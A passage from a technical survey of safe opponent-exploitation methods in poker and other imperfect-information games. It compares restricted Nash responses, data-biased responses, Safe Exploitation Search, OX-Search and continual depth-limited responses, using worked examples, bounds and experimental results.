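Up to q = 2/3, both parts rise with q. Beyond that point the first part rises at a rate of 0.4p, while the second falls at a rate of 2(1 − p). Picking heads more often pays only if

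0.4p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 5/6.

The restricted Nash response is therefore the equilibrium strategy for every p below 5/6. Above 5/6 it is "always heads", which has a gain of 2/15 and an exploitability of 2/3. At p = 5/6 the bound is 2/15 × 5 = 2/3, which equals the exploitability of "always heads".

Player 1 has no reason to stop partway to "always heads" because every step towards it adds five units of exploitability for each unit of gain. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the most exploitability that player 1 will accept per unit of gain. No step is worthwhile when the ratio is below five, and every step is worthwhile when it is above five.

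The free player 2's strategy also helps explain the jump. The free player makes up for the model's excess of heads by picking tails more often, so that heads still comes up two times in three overall and player 1 has nothing to exploit. At p = 0.5, the free player picks heads only 53% of the time. At p = 5/6, it has to pick tails every time, and for any larger p, heads comes up more than two times in three even if the free player always picks tails.

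### Why these responses are the best trade-offs

The gain–exploitability frontier shows the most that any strategy can gain against the model at each level of exploitability. Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response with p above zero lies on this frontier, so if a response has exploitability ε, no ε-safe strategy earns more against the model. If some strategy were no more exploitable but gained more, it would also earn more in the modified game, and the response would not be the best strategy there.

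Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the response along the frontier from an equilibrium strategy to a best response. Parts of the frontier may be straight, and in the coin game all of it is. Every point on a straight part is a solution for the same value of p, so the solver may return any of them. In the coin game that value is 5/6, and player 1 would have to choose among the solutions there to get a particular exploitability, such as the 0.1 in McCracken and Bowling's method.

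For very small p, the response is the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against the model. This gains nothing in the coin game, but it can in other games. Milec and colleagues calculated that, against an opponent who acts completely at random, it would collect 33% of the best response's gain in Leduc hold'em and 46% in six-card Goofspiel.

A simpler way to limit risk is to mix two complete strategies. Before each game, player 1 picks the best response with some fixed probability and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. The gain rises in proportion to that probability, and exploitability rises at most in proportion. In the coin game no method does better, because every strategy between 2/3 heads and "always heads" is a mixture of those two.

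In larger games, the opponent usually makes several mistakes, and exploiting some of them adds less exploitability per unit of gain than exploiting others. A mixture exploits all of them at once, whereas a restricted Nash response starts with those that add the least. Suppose player 1 plays two coin games at the same time. According to the model, player 2 picks heads 80% of the time in the first and every time in the second. Always picking heads in the second game gains 1/3 for an exploitability of 2/3, which is two units of exploitability per unit of gain, compared with five in the first game. With p = 0.75, player 1 accepts up to three, so it always picks heads in the second game and keeps to the equilibrium strategy in the first.

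| Strategy for both games | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| Even mixture of best response and equilibrium | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Restricted Nash response, p = 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

### The poker experiments of 2007

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted Nash responses to models of the same seven programs. They chose p for each model so that the response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/g within the abstraction. They compared the responses with CFR5, a near-equilibrium strategy from the same abstraction. The last two columns of the table give each response's average result against all seven programs and CFR5. All figures are in mbb/g.

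| Target program | CFR5 wins | Best response wins | Restricted response wins | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

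Against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, the limit on exploitability reduced the possible profit by almost three quarters, but the restricted responses still won six or seven times as much as CFR5. Against the three S programs, the limit hardly reduced the profit, and the restricted response to S1239 won slightly more than the best response did. This can happen because both are responses to a model that differs a little from the program.

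The restricted responses were also much less sensitive to the choice of target. The response to S1399 won 105 mbb/g from S1239, just 6 less than the response to S1239 itself. The largest loss by a restricted response was 45 mbb/g, compared with 701 for a best response. But CFR5 averaged 56 mbb/g against the same field, so a restricted response to the wrong program was usually no better than equilibrium play.

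The full best responses to PsOpti4 and A80 (p = 1) were exploitable for several thousand mbb/g in the abstraction. Lowering p slightly removed much of that exploitability and gave up little of the gain against these opponents.

Johanson and colleagues then built two teams, one of best responses and one of restricted responses, to the same four programs. During a match of 1,000 hands, a learning rule used the results so far to choose which member played. Against the four targets, the best-response team won more on average, but only because of its huge profit from A80, and it did worse than CFR5 against the other three. A more realistic test used BluffBot and Monash, which other groups had entered in the 2006 computer poker competition. The restricted team won more from them than CFR5 did, and the best-response team won less. The restricted responses apparently exploited weaknesses that many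 programs of the period shared.

### Trusting the model more in some places than in others

A restricted Nash response uses one number, p, for the whole model, but a model built by watching an opponent is more reliable in common situations than in rare ones. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed how much this matters, using an opponent called Orange. Orange played a strategy computed for a version of limit hold'em in which the winner collects 7% extra, which made it too aggressive in the normal game. Within the abstraction, no strategy could gain more than 28 mbb/g against it.

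The restricted Nash responses went wrong in three ways:

- With a model from a million observed games, raising p increased winnings against the model but eventually reduced them against Orange itself. The responses were exploiting accidents in the data.
- With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable.
- If the observations came from Orange playing against itself, they were useless. The model had no data for situations that Orange avoids, and its assumption that Orange would always call there was often wrong.

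The data-biased response sets the trust separately at each information set. If c(I) is the trust at information set I, player 2 takes action a there with probability

c(I) × the model's probability of a + (1 − c(I)) × the free player's probability of a.

The program then solves the game with this restriction on player 2 and uses player 1's equilibrium strategy as the response. Where there are no observations, c(I) is zero and player 2 can choose any action. No guess about unobserved situations is needed, because player 1's strategy already accounts for the worst case in them.

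Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for turning the number of observations n at an information set into trust. Each has an adjustable maximum.

| Rule | Trust after n observations | Did the response overfit? |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The maximum, if n is at least 1 | Yes |
| Ten step | The maximum, if n is at least 10 | No |
| Linear | Rises evenly to the maximum at n = 10 | No |
| Curve | Maximum × n/(n + s), with s = 1 | No |

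The one-step rule already removes the guesses about unobserved situations, so its failure shows that small samples were also a problem. The other three rules still worked with a maximum of 1. With the linear rule, 100 or 1,000 observed games brought only a small profit, but the responses became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum stayed below 1. Observing Orange play itself now helped too, although less than observing games against the trivial player.

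The curve can be interpreted as a prior belief, as if player 1 had already seen s actions at each information set and an adversary had chosen them. After n real observations, these imaginary actions have a weight of s/(n + s). Johanson and Bowling proved that, if the curve's maximum is 1, the response is the best strategy against the least favourable prior of strength at most s.

In the coin game, player 2 has only one information set, so the curve gives p = n/(n + s). If 80% of the observed choices are heads, player 1 switches to "always heads" once n is more than 5s. With s = 1, eight heads in ten games would be enough. That is weak evidence for switching, since an equilibrium player picks heads at least eight times in ten about 30% of the time. With s = 20, player 1 would need more than 100 games.

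Setting trust separately at each information set weakens the theoretical guarantee. The simple bound depends on a single hidden draw, which splits player 1's payoff into a part against the model and a part against a free opponent. The payoff no longer splits that way if player 2 may be free at one information set and bound to the model at the next. The response still earns at least the game's value against any opponent who follows the model with probability at least c(I) at every information set I, because an equilibrium strategy earns at least that much and the best strategy for the restricted game cannot do worse.

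Li and Huang deal with the missing bound by measuring exploitability directly. Their program computes a response with the same trust p at every information set, then calculates how much a perfect opponent would win against it. If that amount exceeds a set limit, the program discards the response and tries a lower p. Because the program checks the exact strategy it is about to play, an error in the model can reduce profit but cannot push exploitability above the limit.

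Their experiments in Leduc hold'em also confirm that mixtures can be a poor way to limit risk. Given the exact strategy of an opponent who calls far too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 collected 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Li and Huang then used models estimated during play against 24 different opponents. An even mixture of best response and equilibrium gained an average of 0.227 chips per hand, compared with 0.193 for the restricted response with p = 0.5. But the worst mixture was exploitable for 2.04 chips, and the worst restricted response for only 0.14. The best point on the frontier differed widely between opponents, and against a mild one almost no gain was possible at low exploitability.

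### The cost of changing the model

An equilibrium strategy works against every opponent, so a program needs to compute it only once. A restricted Nash response or data-biased response is computed for one opponent model and one level of trust in that model, so the program has to solve the whole game again when either changes.

In 2007, computing a restricted Nash response took less than a day on one processor in an abstraction of limit hold'em with 6.45 billion positions. The full game has about 140 million times as many positions. Computing a best response in the same abstraction took roughly ten minutes.

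A program can solve small games during a match. Li and Huang's program needed 6.6 seconds for each response in Leduc hold'em, and 35 seconds in a version with five card ranks instead of three, which has 780 information sets. The exploitability checks took only 3 and 12 milliseconds. Even so, the program updated its strategy only six times in an 800-hand match. Solving the whole game of no-limit hold'em even once is impossible, so Milec and colleagues developed a depth-limited version that computes the response during play.

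## Can search profit from a guess about what the opponent holds?

A program can avoid solving the whole game by searching only the subgame that play has reached. Two such search methods also rely much less on the opponent model than a restricted Nash response does, because they use it only to estimate the opponent's range at the start of the subgame. For example, if a poker player always raises with a pair and raises half the time with anything else, a raise doubles the odds that the player has a pair. Both methods then assume that the opponent will play perfectly for the rest of the game.

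Unsafe solving could use such an estimate directly, by dealing the opponent's hands with the estimated probabilities. But in the coin game it can return "always heads" even when the assumed range is correct, so each method adds some protection against other ranges.

### Safe Exploitation Search

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, combined unsafe solving with the max-margin gadget. They call the result Safe Exploitation Search (SES). As in max-margin solving, the margin at an information set I is how far player 2's best-response value there falls below the stored value. In SES, though, the stored value is what player 2 earns at I when both players follow the blueprint. SES looks for the subgame strategy that maximises

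α × Σ p̂(I) × (margin at I) + (1 − α) × (the smallest margin).

Here p̂(I) is the estimated probability that player 2 is at I, and α is the weight on exploitation, between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives max-margin solving, and setting it to 1 gives unsafe solving with the estimated range.

Suppose player 1's blueprint in the coin game is the equilibrium strategy, and player 2 picks heads 80% of the time according to the model. If player 1 picks heads with probability q, the margins are q − 2/3 after heads and 2(1 − q) − 2/3 after tails. As q increases beyond 2/3, the first part of the objective rises at a rate of 0.4α and the second falls at a rate of 2(1 − α). Player 1 therefore plays the equilibrium strategy until α exceeds 5/6, then switches to "always heads". The restricted Nash response switches at the same point, because player 2 has no decisions left in this subgame and so the range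 fully describes player 2's strategy.

To solve for this objective with CFR, Liu and colleagues built a gadget game:

1. A chance move picks one of two copies of the subgame, the exploitation copy with probability α and the safety copy with probability 1 − α. Player 2 learns which one, but player 1 does not.
2. In both copies, the program subtracts the stored values from player 2's payoffs.
3. In the safety copy, player 2 chooses which information set to start from.
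4. In the exploitation copy, chance deals player 2's information set with the probabilities p̂.
5. In either copy, chance then picks a position within the information set, and both players play on freely.

In a restricted Nash response, player 1 also doesn't know which of two copies it is in. But player 2 must follow the model throughout one copy, whereas in SES player 2 can play freely once chance has dealt the hands.

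### How quickly the safety bound loosens

Let σ′ be player 1's strategy after the search, and let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that player 1 could reach by changing the blueprint only inside the subgames. The safety theorem is

exploitability of σ′ ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α),

provided that (2τ + 1)α is less than 1. The other two symbols measure errors:

- Δ is the largest difference between a stored value and player 2's best-response value against σ* at the same information set.
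- τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated range and an equilibrium range, |p̂(I) − p̃(I)| / p̃(I). The equilibrium range p̃ is the one player 2 would have in an equilibrium with σ*.

At α = 0 the bound is 2Δ, the same as for max-margin solving with estimated values. The table shows the factor that multiplies Δ for larger α.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
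|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4 |
| τ = 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | no bound |
| τ = 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 5 | 20 | no bound | no bound |

σ* already does as well as possible against the equilibrium range. If player 1 changes σ* to do better against some hands, it must lose at least as much against others, weighted by how often each hand occurs in that range. An estimate with the same weights therefore gives player 1 no reason to make such a change. The more the estimate's weights differ from those of the equilibrium range, the more attractive such changes become.

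Even a perfect model can give a large τ, because τ compares the estimate with what an equilibrium player would hold. The opponents most worth exploiting play nothing like an equilibrium. If the model rules out even one hand that an equilibrium player might hold, τ is at least 1. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses*, Milec and colleagues point out that the bound then becomes infinite at α = 1/3. They expect τ to be large in practice because it is the maximum over every information set in every subgame.

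But the strategy does not necessarily become exploitable when the theorem stops applying. In the coin game, τ is 0.4 for the 80% player, so the theorem stops applying at α = 5/9, but Player 1 still plays the equilibrium strategy until α reaches 5/6.

### What SES is guaranteed to win

A second theorem concerns player 1's expected payoff against an opponent who enters the subgame with its real range and then plays perfectly:

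payoff of σ′ ≥ payoff of σ* + ((1 − α)/α) × (η − 2Δ) − εη.

The estimation error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and the real range, so it lies between 0 and 2. The quantity η measures how much player 1 has conceded. It is the largest increase in player 2's best-response value at any information set when player 1 plays σ′ instead of σ*. If there are several subgames, each has its own largest increase, and η is the smallest of them.

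SES concedes something against one hand only if it expects to gain enough against the others. The theorem uses this condition to guarantee a minimum profit, minus a penalty for errors in the range. In the coin game at α = 5/6, "always heads" concedes η = 2/3 after tails. With exact stored values and a correct range, the guaranteed profit is 1/5 × 2/3, or about 0.13, which is exactly what "always heads" gains against the 80% player. If player 2 actually picks heads 60% of the time, the error in the range, ε, is 0.4 and the guarantee falls to −0.13, while the actual result is a loss of 0.07.

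Player 1 cannot use the theorem to work out before the search how much it will gain, because η depends on the solution. When α is small, the theorem also subtracts a large term for errors in the stored values, which is 18Δ at α = 0.1.

### Adaptation safety

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, object that SES may be more exploitable than the blueprint and may also earn less. They also consider an equilibrium the wrong standard for safety in large games, because no program can compute one and every available strategy is therefore exploitable to some degree. In their view, a player who accepts the blueprint's risk might as well take the same amount of risk to exploit the opponent.

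They call a method adaptation safe if, for every blueprint σ, it produces a strategy σ′ with

exploitability of σ′ ≤ exploitability of σ.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The blueprint plays rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it earns 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 per game on average. No opponent can do better, so its exploitability is 1/4. If the player switches to rock 1/2, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/4, it earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 against scissors. The most damaging opponent is now one who always plays paper, and that opponent also wins 1/4. The player has therefore gained half a point per game against the opponent who always plays scissors, without becoming more exploitable.

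### OX-Search

Ge and colleagues' own method, Opponent-eXploitation Search or OX-Search, maximises

Σ p̂(I) × (margin at I), subject to margin at I ≥ 0 for every I.

The stored values are now player 2's best-response values against the blueprint. OX-Search uses the same constraint as the re-solving gadget and, among the strategies that satisfy it, chooses the one that does best against the estimated range. There is no α to tune. The proof of adaptation safety is the same as for re-solving.

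OX-Search is stricter than adaptation safety requires, and it would not find the new strategy in the rock-paper-scissors example. Suppose the search starts after the opponent has secretly chosen. Against the blueprint, the opponent expects −1/4 with rock, 0 with paper and 1/4 with scissors. Against the new strategy, it expects 0, 1/4 and −1/4, so the constraint fails for rock and paper. The three numbers sum to zero for any strategy, so the player can lower one only by raising another, and OX-Search must return the blueprint. The same happens in the coin game with the half-heads blueprint, where adaptation safety would allow any q from 1/2 to 3/4.

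OX-Search can profit where the blueprint makes mistakes that the player can correct without losing anything, whatever the opponent holds. For example, in the version of matching pennies where player 1 may forfeit a point, the blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise picks heads. The model might predict that player 2 picks heads 80% of the time.

| Player 1's strategy | Earns after heads | Earns after tails | Earns against the model | Exploitability |
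|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Max-margin: heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| OX-Search: always heads | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If player 1 stops forfeiting, it can put half of its choices to better use. Max-margin solving divides the benefit evenly between heads and tails, while OX-Search directs it to whichever one the model predicts player 2 has.

If the model is wrong, adaptation safety still holds, because the constraint does not involve p̂. Some of the profit is guaranteed too. Ge and colleagues proved that, against an opponent with any real range p who plays perfectly from then on,

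payoff of σ′ ≥ payoff of the blueprint + (1 − ε)δ.

Here δ is the margin that max-margin solving would achieve, and ε is now the largest relative overestimate, (p̂(I) − p(I)) / p̂(I), which is at most 1. In the forfeit game δ is 0.75. If player 2 really picks heads half the time, ε is 0.375, so player 1 improves on the blueprint by at least 0.47. The actual improvement is 0.75. If the model expects a hand that the opponent never holds, ε is 1 and the theorem guarantees only that player 1 does no worse than with the blueprint. These comparisons assume that the opponent plays the subgame perfectly. If the opponent makes mistakes there, the blueprint might profit from them more than the new strategy does.

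### How the gadget enforces the constraint

OX-Search's gadget also has two copies of the subgame, with player 2's payoffs reduced by the stored values. Let k be the number of player 2's information sets at the top of the subgame.

1. With probability 1/(kβ + 1), play enters the exploitation copy, where chance deals player 2's information set according to p̂.
2. Otherwise play enters the safety copy, where chance deals each information set equally often. Player 2 can then leave with a payoff of zero or continue.

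Wherever player 1 breaks the constraint, player 2 gains by continuing, and β sets how much player 1 loses for each violation. If β is too small, player 1 may accept the loss because it gains more in the exploitation copy. If player 2 continues with certainty at some information set, β may be too small, and the program should raise it and solve again. If the program keeps β fixed instead, exploitability can exceed the blueprint's by at most the difference between the best and worst payoffs, divided by β.

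Ge and colleagues fixed β in their experiments. In flop hold'em they used k = 400 and kβ = 50, so β was 1/8 and the theorem allows exploitability to increase by eight times the spread of payoffs. No strategy could be that exploitable, so the evidence for safety in this game comes entirely from measurement. In liar's dice, some of their solutions violated the constraint, and they suggest using a larger β for that game.

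### Results in Leduc and flop hold'em

Both teams created opponents by distorting a near-equilibrium strategy. At a chosen share of information sets, they multiplied the probability of each action by a random number between 0 and 1 and rescaled. The resulting players are strong. Even with 70% of information sets distorted, the average distance from equilibrium per information set was 0.132, compared with 1.036 for a random strategy. Both teams added errors of known size to the opponent's true range instead of building a model from observed play.

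In Leduc hold'em, Liu and colleagues found little to gain, since the blueprint and most of the opponents were already close to equilibrium. In flop hold'em, winnings rose with α when the range was exact and when it had errors of up to 0.6. With small errors, exploitability even fell as α increased. This fits the theorem, because these opponents' ranges were close to an equilibrium range, which made τ small.

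SES was also compared with restricted Nash responses in flop hold'em. Given the same ten seconds of processor time per round as SES, the restricted response could not converge and did much worse. With about 190 seconds, it won about as much as SES but was more exploitable. The comparison shows how much computation search saves when the opponent model keeps changing, but it is weaker evidence of how the two methods would compare if both had converged.

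A variant of SES that fixed the opponent's whole strategy in the exploitation copy provided a more direct test of using only the range. The table gives results against opponents with 30% of information sets distorted, using a model with errors. The published table does not include the game or the unit.

| Weight on the model | Exploitability, full model | Exploitability, range only | Winnings, full model | Winnings, range only |
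|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 134.4 | 42.0 | −27.2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 981.5 | 55.1 | −88.9 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that exploiting the opponent's range is more robust than exploiting its predicted actions. With this model, using the predicted actions did very badly, while SES lost little even at full weight. They label the error in this table as 0.1, but that label is doubtful because they report identical SES results for an error of 0.5 and better results for 0.3. In the results for 0.3, the full model often won more than SES. Against opponents with 70% of information sets distorted, at a weight of 0.7, the full model won 28.3 and SES won 15.3, compared with 12.4 for either method at a weight of zero. The full model was also more exploitable, at 73.9 compared with 27.1 for SES.

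Ge and colleagues compared OX-Search with SES and the full-model variant, both at a weight of 0.3. OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint in Leduc and flop hold'em, no matter how inaccurate the range was. SES also reduced exploitability in flop hold'em but did less well in Leduc. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to the finer grouping of hands that the search used in flop hold'em, which corrects errors in the blueprint whether or not the model is accurate.

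OX-Search won about as much as SES in Leduc and more than both other methods in flop hold'em. It also did best when the opponent had changed to a stronger strategy after the program built its model. The amounts were small, and the scales of the charts for fixed opponents span only 8 mbb/g in Leduc and 15 in flop hold'em. Against more heavily distorted opponents in Leduc, OX-Search stayed safe but exploited them less than the other two methods. It had more room to exploit opponents when the blueprint was weaker, as one would expect of a method that corrects the blueprint's mistakes.

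### What the range leaves out

An opponent's range reflects its past choices, so it doesn't show whether the opponent will fold too often on the last betting round. Neither method would profit from knowing this, because both assume perfect play from the start of the subgame. Ge and colleagues say the main thing their method lacks is predictions of future actions. They suggest searching again at each new information set, which updates the range as the hand goes on and keeps adaptation safety, but each search still assumes that the opponent will make no further mistakes.

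In a perfect-information game, the subgame starts from a single position, so there is no range to estimate. The average margin and the smallest margin are therefore equal, and α has no effect. Milec and colleagues observe that simultaneous moves do not help if they are the only hidden information. They tested this with two rounds of a lopsided rock-paper-scissors, in which the players learn the result after each round. SES gained nothing. The variant with a full model exploited only the second round and achieved half of the possible gain. SES has a range to exploit in the coin game only because the search begins after player 2 has picked, and it would have none if the search began a move earlier.

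Milec and colleagues also tested SES in Leduc hold'em, against random strategies and strategies from the first few rounds of CFR. SES was almost unexploitable, but it gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy, meaning the one that earns the most against the opponent. Their own method, CDRNR, which uses a full model within the search, gained more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy, with exploitability close to zero. They also state that SES is often worse than the best equilibrium strategy, which is a stronger criticism than their Leduc results support.

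Liu and colleagues illustrate SES with a small matrix game that shows how it can gain without risk. The opponent always makes the same bad choice. The blueprint, an equilibrium strategy, earns 6.95 against it, and a best response earns 10 but could lose 100 if the opponent chose differently. SES finds a different equilibrium strategy, which earns 9.9. In this example, the program uses the range to choose which equilibrium strategy to play. In the better set of their poker results, raising the weight from 0 to 0.7 against the weakest opponents also increased winnings, by 2.9 for SES and 15.9 for the full model.

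A recent comparison is more favourable to the range-based methods. In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used them as baselines for their own program, which learns when to depart from its blueprint during a long match. The table gives the results in Leduc hold'em.

| Method | Extra winnings over the blueprint against weak opponents | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 0.016 |
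| SES | 0.056 | 0.047 |
| OX-Search | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Best response to the model | 0.110 | 0.156 |

Both range-based methods won about half as much as the best response, and more than the restricted Nash response. In a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, SES won 29.5 mbb/g more than the blueprint, and OX-Search won 34.2 more. But these gains came with more risk than the earlier papers reported. In Leduc, OX-Search was two and a half times as exploitable as its blueprint, which its theorem rules out for an exact solution. Too low a value of β or errors in solving the gadget could explain this. Because the gains came with added risk, they do not contradict the results of Milec and colleagues, who found small gains for a version of SES that took almost no risk.

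*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, by Milec and colleagues, describes OX-Search and SES as having strong safety guarantees but being less able to adapt. The description of their safety guarantees fits OX-Search better than SES, whose bound disappears for many models even though its measured exploitability is usually low.

That low exploitability is worth most when the model is poor or when the opponent may be playing badly at first to provoke a response it can then exploit. In small games, Li and Huang can guard against both by measuring each response before playing it. In large games the best equilibrium strategy can't be computed, so even a method that only matches its winnings would be useful. With a good model, however, caution sacrifices more winnings. In Liu and colleagues' results against the weakest opponents, the full model won 13 more than SES with a weight of 0.7 and was exploitable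 for 47 more. On those figures, SES is the better choice only if player 1 expects to meet a perfect opponent more than about a fifth of the time.

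## How does depth-limited search respond to a full model of the opponent?

SES and OX-Search use the opponent model only to estimate what the opponent holds when a search begins. A full model also predicts what the opponent will do next, and a search can use those predictions down to its depth limit. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses*, Milec and colleagues present two methods that do this. Continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) aims for the largest profit and ignores the risk. Continual depth-limited restricted Nash response (CDRNR) limits the risk using the probability p from the restricted Nash response. Both methods can respond to a new model during play, and they assume the opponent plays perfectly beyond the depth limit.

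### Searching for a best response

CDBR resembles DeepStack's continual re-solving, except that the opponent's strategy is already filled in:

1. The program builds the game tree from the start of the game to the depth limit. Inside this tree, player 2 follows the model at every decision.
2. At the depth limit, an ordinary range-based value function supplies the values that would result if both players played an equilibrium from there.
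3. The program uses CFR to find the strategy that earns player 1 the most in this tree, and plays it.
4. When play passes the depth limit, the program builds the next subgame. Player 2's range there comes from the model, and player 1's comes from its own earlier strategy, which it can no longer change.
5. The program searches the new subgame in the same way, and continues until the game ends.

A gadget protects player 1 against ranges other than the assumed one. CDBR needs no gadget because it assumes the model's range is correct. Without the gadget, each search takes less computation than an ordinary depth-limited search.

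A value function trained for one particular opponent would earn more. But training takes a lot of computation, and a program that updated its model of the opponent after every hand would have to retrain the value function each time. The equilibrium value function needs training only once for each game, and then works with any model of the opponent.

The profit depends on which of the opponent's decisions the search tree includes. Suppose that in the coin game, the model has player 2 pick heads 80% of the time. If the tree includes player 2's choice, player 1 picks heads every time and gains 0.13. If player 1 picks first and the search stops there, the value function treats player 2 as a perfect player, so CDBR returns the equilibrium strategy and gains nothing.

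In a small game, a program can compute a best response in a single backward pass. CDBR can't do this, because the values at the depth limit change with player 1's own strategy. It has to adjust the strategy and the values together over many rounds, as in the search for an equilibrium. One thing is simpler, though. CFR normally has to average its strategies over all rounds, but Milec and colleagues proved that CDBR can keep the strategy from the best single round. After t rounds, that strategy falls short of the best possible payoff in the tree by at most

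Δ × |I| × √(A/t) + N × ε.

The first term is the usual CFR bound, where Δ is the spread of payoffs, |I| is the number of player 1's information sets in the tree, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In the second term, N is the number of information sets where the value function replaces further search, and ε is the value function's largest error.

If the value function and the solutions are exact, CDBR earns at least the game's value against the model. In the first search, player 1 could play an equilibrium strategy, which earns at least the game's value against anyone, so the best strategy in the tree earns at least as much. In the next subgame, player 1 can secure the payoff given by the value function, because that payoff was calculated against a perfect opponent. If the model plays worse, player 1 can only do better. The expected payoff therefore never falls from one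 search to the next.

### Why a deeper search can earn less

This guarantee is weak, because an equilibrium strategy also earns at least the game's value and sometimes earns much more. Milec and colleagues show this with a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. If both coins show tails, player 2 may choose to pay 10 instead of 1. A rational player 2 would never pay the 10, so in equilibrium both players pick heads half the time, and the value of the game is 1/2. The modeled opponent, however, picks heads two times in three and always pays the 10 when both coins show tails.

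Suppose player 1 picks first, without player 2 seeing the choice. The table shows what CDBR does at different depths.

| What the search includes | Player 1's strategy | Earns against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's choice only | Heads half the time | 2 |
| Both players' choices of coin | Always heads | 2/3 |
| The whole game | Always tails | 10/3 |

The shallowest search uses nothing from the model and returns the equilibrium strategy. That strategy picks tails half the time, so it still receives the 10 in one game out of six. The middle search finds that player 2 picks heads too often, but it values a match on tails at only 1 because the decision that yields 10 lies beyond the depth limit. It therefore always picks heads. This exploits a small mistake but steers play away from a much larger one, which only the deepest search reaches.

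In Leduc hold'em, searching further ahead also usually increased the gain but sometimes reduced it. A program cannot predict which will happen without examining the part of the game that the depth limit excludes.

### Adding protection

CDBR is as brittle as an ordinary best response. One simple remedy is to run CDBR and an equilibrium search side by side and mix their strategies. This takes at most twice as much computation as the equilibrium search alone, and both searches can use the same value function.

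Milec and colleagues mix the two strategies at every decision, and state that the resulting gain and exploitability are weighted averages of the two strategies' values. For gain, the weighted average is exact when the program picks one strategy for a whole game. But mixing separately at each decision can produce sequences of actions that neither strategy would play, so the averages are no longer exact.

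CDRNR offers a better trade-off. It solves the two-copy game of the restricted Nash response one part at a time:

1. It builds the tree to the first depth limit. The model determines player 2's actions in one copy of the game, and the free opponent chooses its own in the other.
2. It uses CFR+ to find the strategy for player 1 that does best across the two copies, with the value function supplying payoffs at the depth limit.
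3. When play passes the depth limit, the program adds the new subgame. Player 1's earlier strategy stays as it was, and the program now looks for the best strategy in the new part.
4. In the copy with the free opponent, a gadget at the top of the subgame allows for the possibility that this opponent acted differently earlier.

CDRNR becomes CDBR at p = 1 and ordinary continual re-solving at p = 0. If the first tree covers the whole game, CDRNR is the restricted Nash response.

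### One tree instead of two

As with an exact restricted Nash response, the program can store one tree and combine the probabilities. For each of player 2's possible holdings, the combined probability of reaching a public state is

p × the model's probability + (1 − p) × the free opponent's probability.

For example, suppose player 2 is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. Both the model and the free opponent always bet a strong hand. The model also bets 60% of weak hands, and the free opponent currently bets 20%. At p = 0.5, the combined opponent bets 40% of its weak hands. After a bet, the strong and weak hands have weights of 1 and 0.4, so the combined range is about 71% strong and 29% weak.

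The program works out the model's probabilities once, before the search. The free opponent's strategy changes in every round of CFR, so the program mixes in that strategy's new probabilities each time.

At the depth limit, the program passes the combined range to the standard value function and re-weights the values it returns, as Milec and colleagues explain in a shorter account of the method. The value function should in principle distinguish a hand in the model's copy of the game from the same hand in the other copy, but the program can merge the two because player 2 faces the same decisions with either. Player 1's range is the same in both copies, and beyond the depth limit player 2 plays perfectly in both. The program can therefore use a value function like DeepStack's without retraining it.

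### Why the usual gadgets misjudge a deliberate risk

The re-solving and max-margin gadgets were designed for a player who wants to be no more exploitable than before. For this purpose, they only have to detect whether the opponent can gain by reaching the subgame. A player who accepts some risk in return for profit also needs to know how large the risk is, and the gadgets can overestimate or underestimate it.

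Milec and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game about a coloured coin. Chance picks a red or a green coin with equal probability. Player 2 sees the colour and places the coin heads up or tails up. Player 1 sees nothing and decides whether to play or quit. Quitting earns nothing, and playing earns player 1 the following amounts:

| | Heads up | Tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Red coin | −4 | −1 |
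| Green coin | −2 | 10 |

In equilibrium player 1 quits, so the value of the game is zero. Now suppose the modelled opponent makes only one mistake, which is to always place the green coin tails up. With the red coin heads up, playing against this opponent earns player 1 an average of (−4 + 10)/2 = 3.

A perfect opponent would place both coins heads up. Player 1 would then earn (−4 − 2)/2 = −3, so the true exploitability of playing is 3. The program needs this number when it starts a search at player 1's decision, after player 2 has placed the coin.

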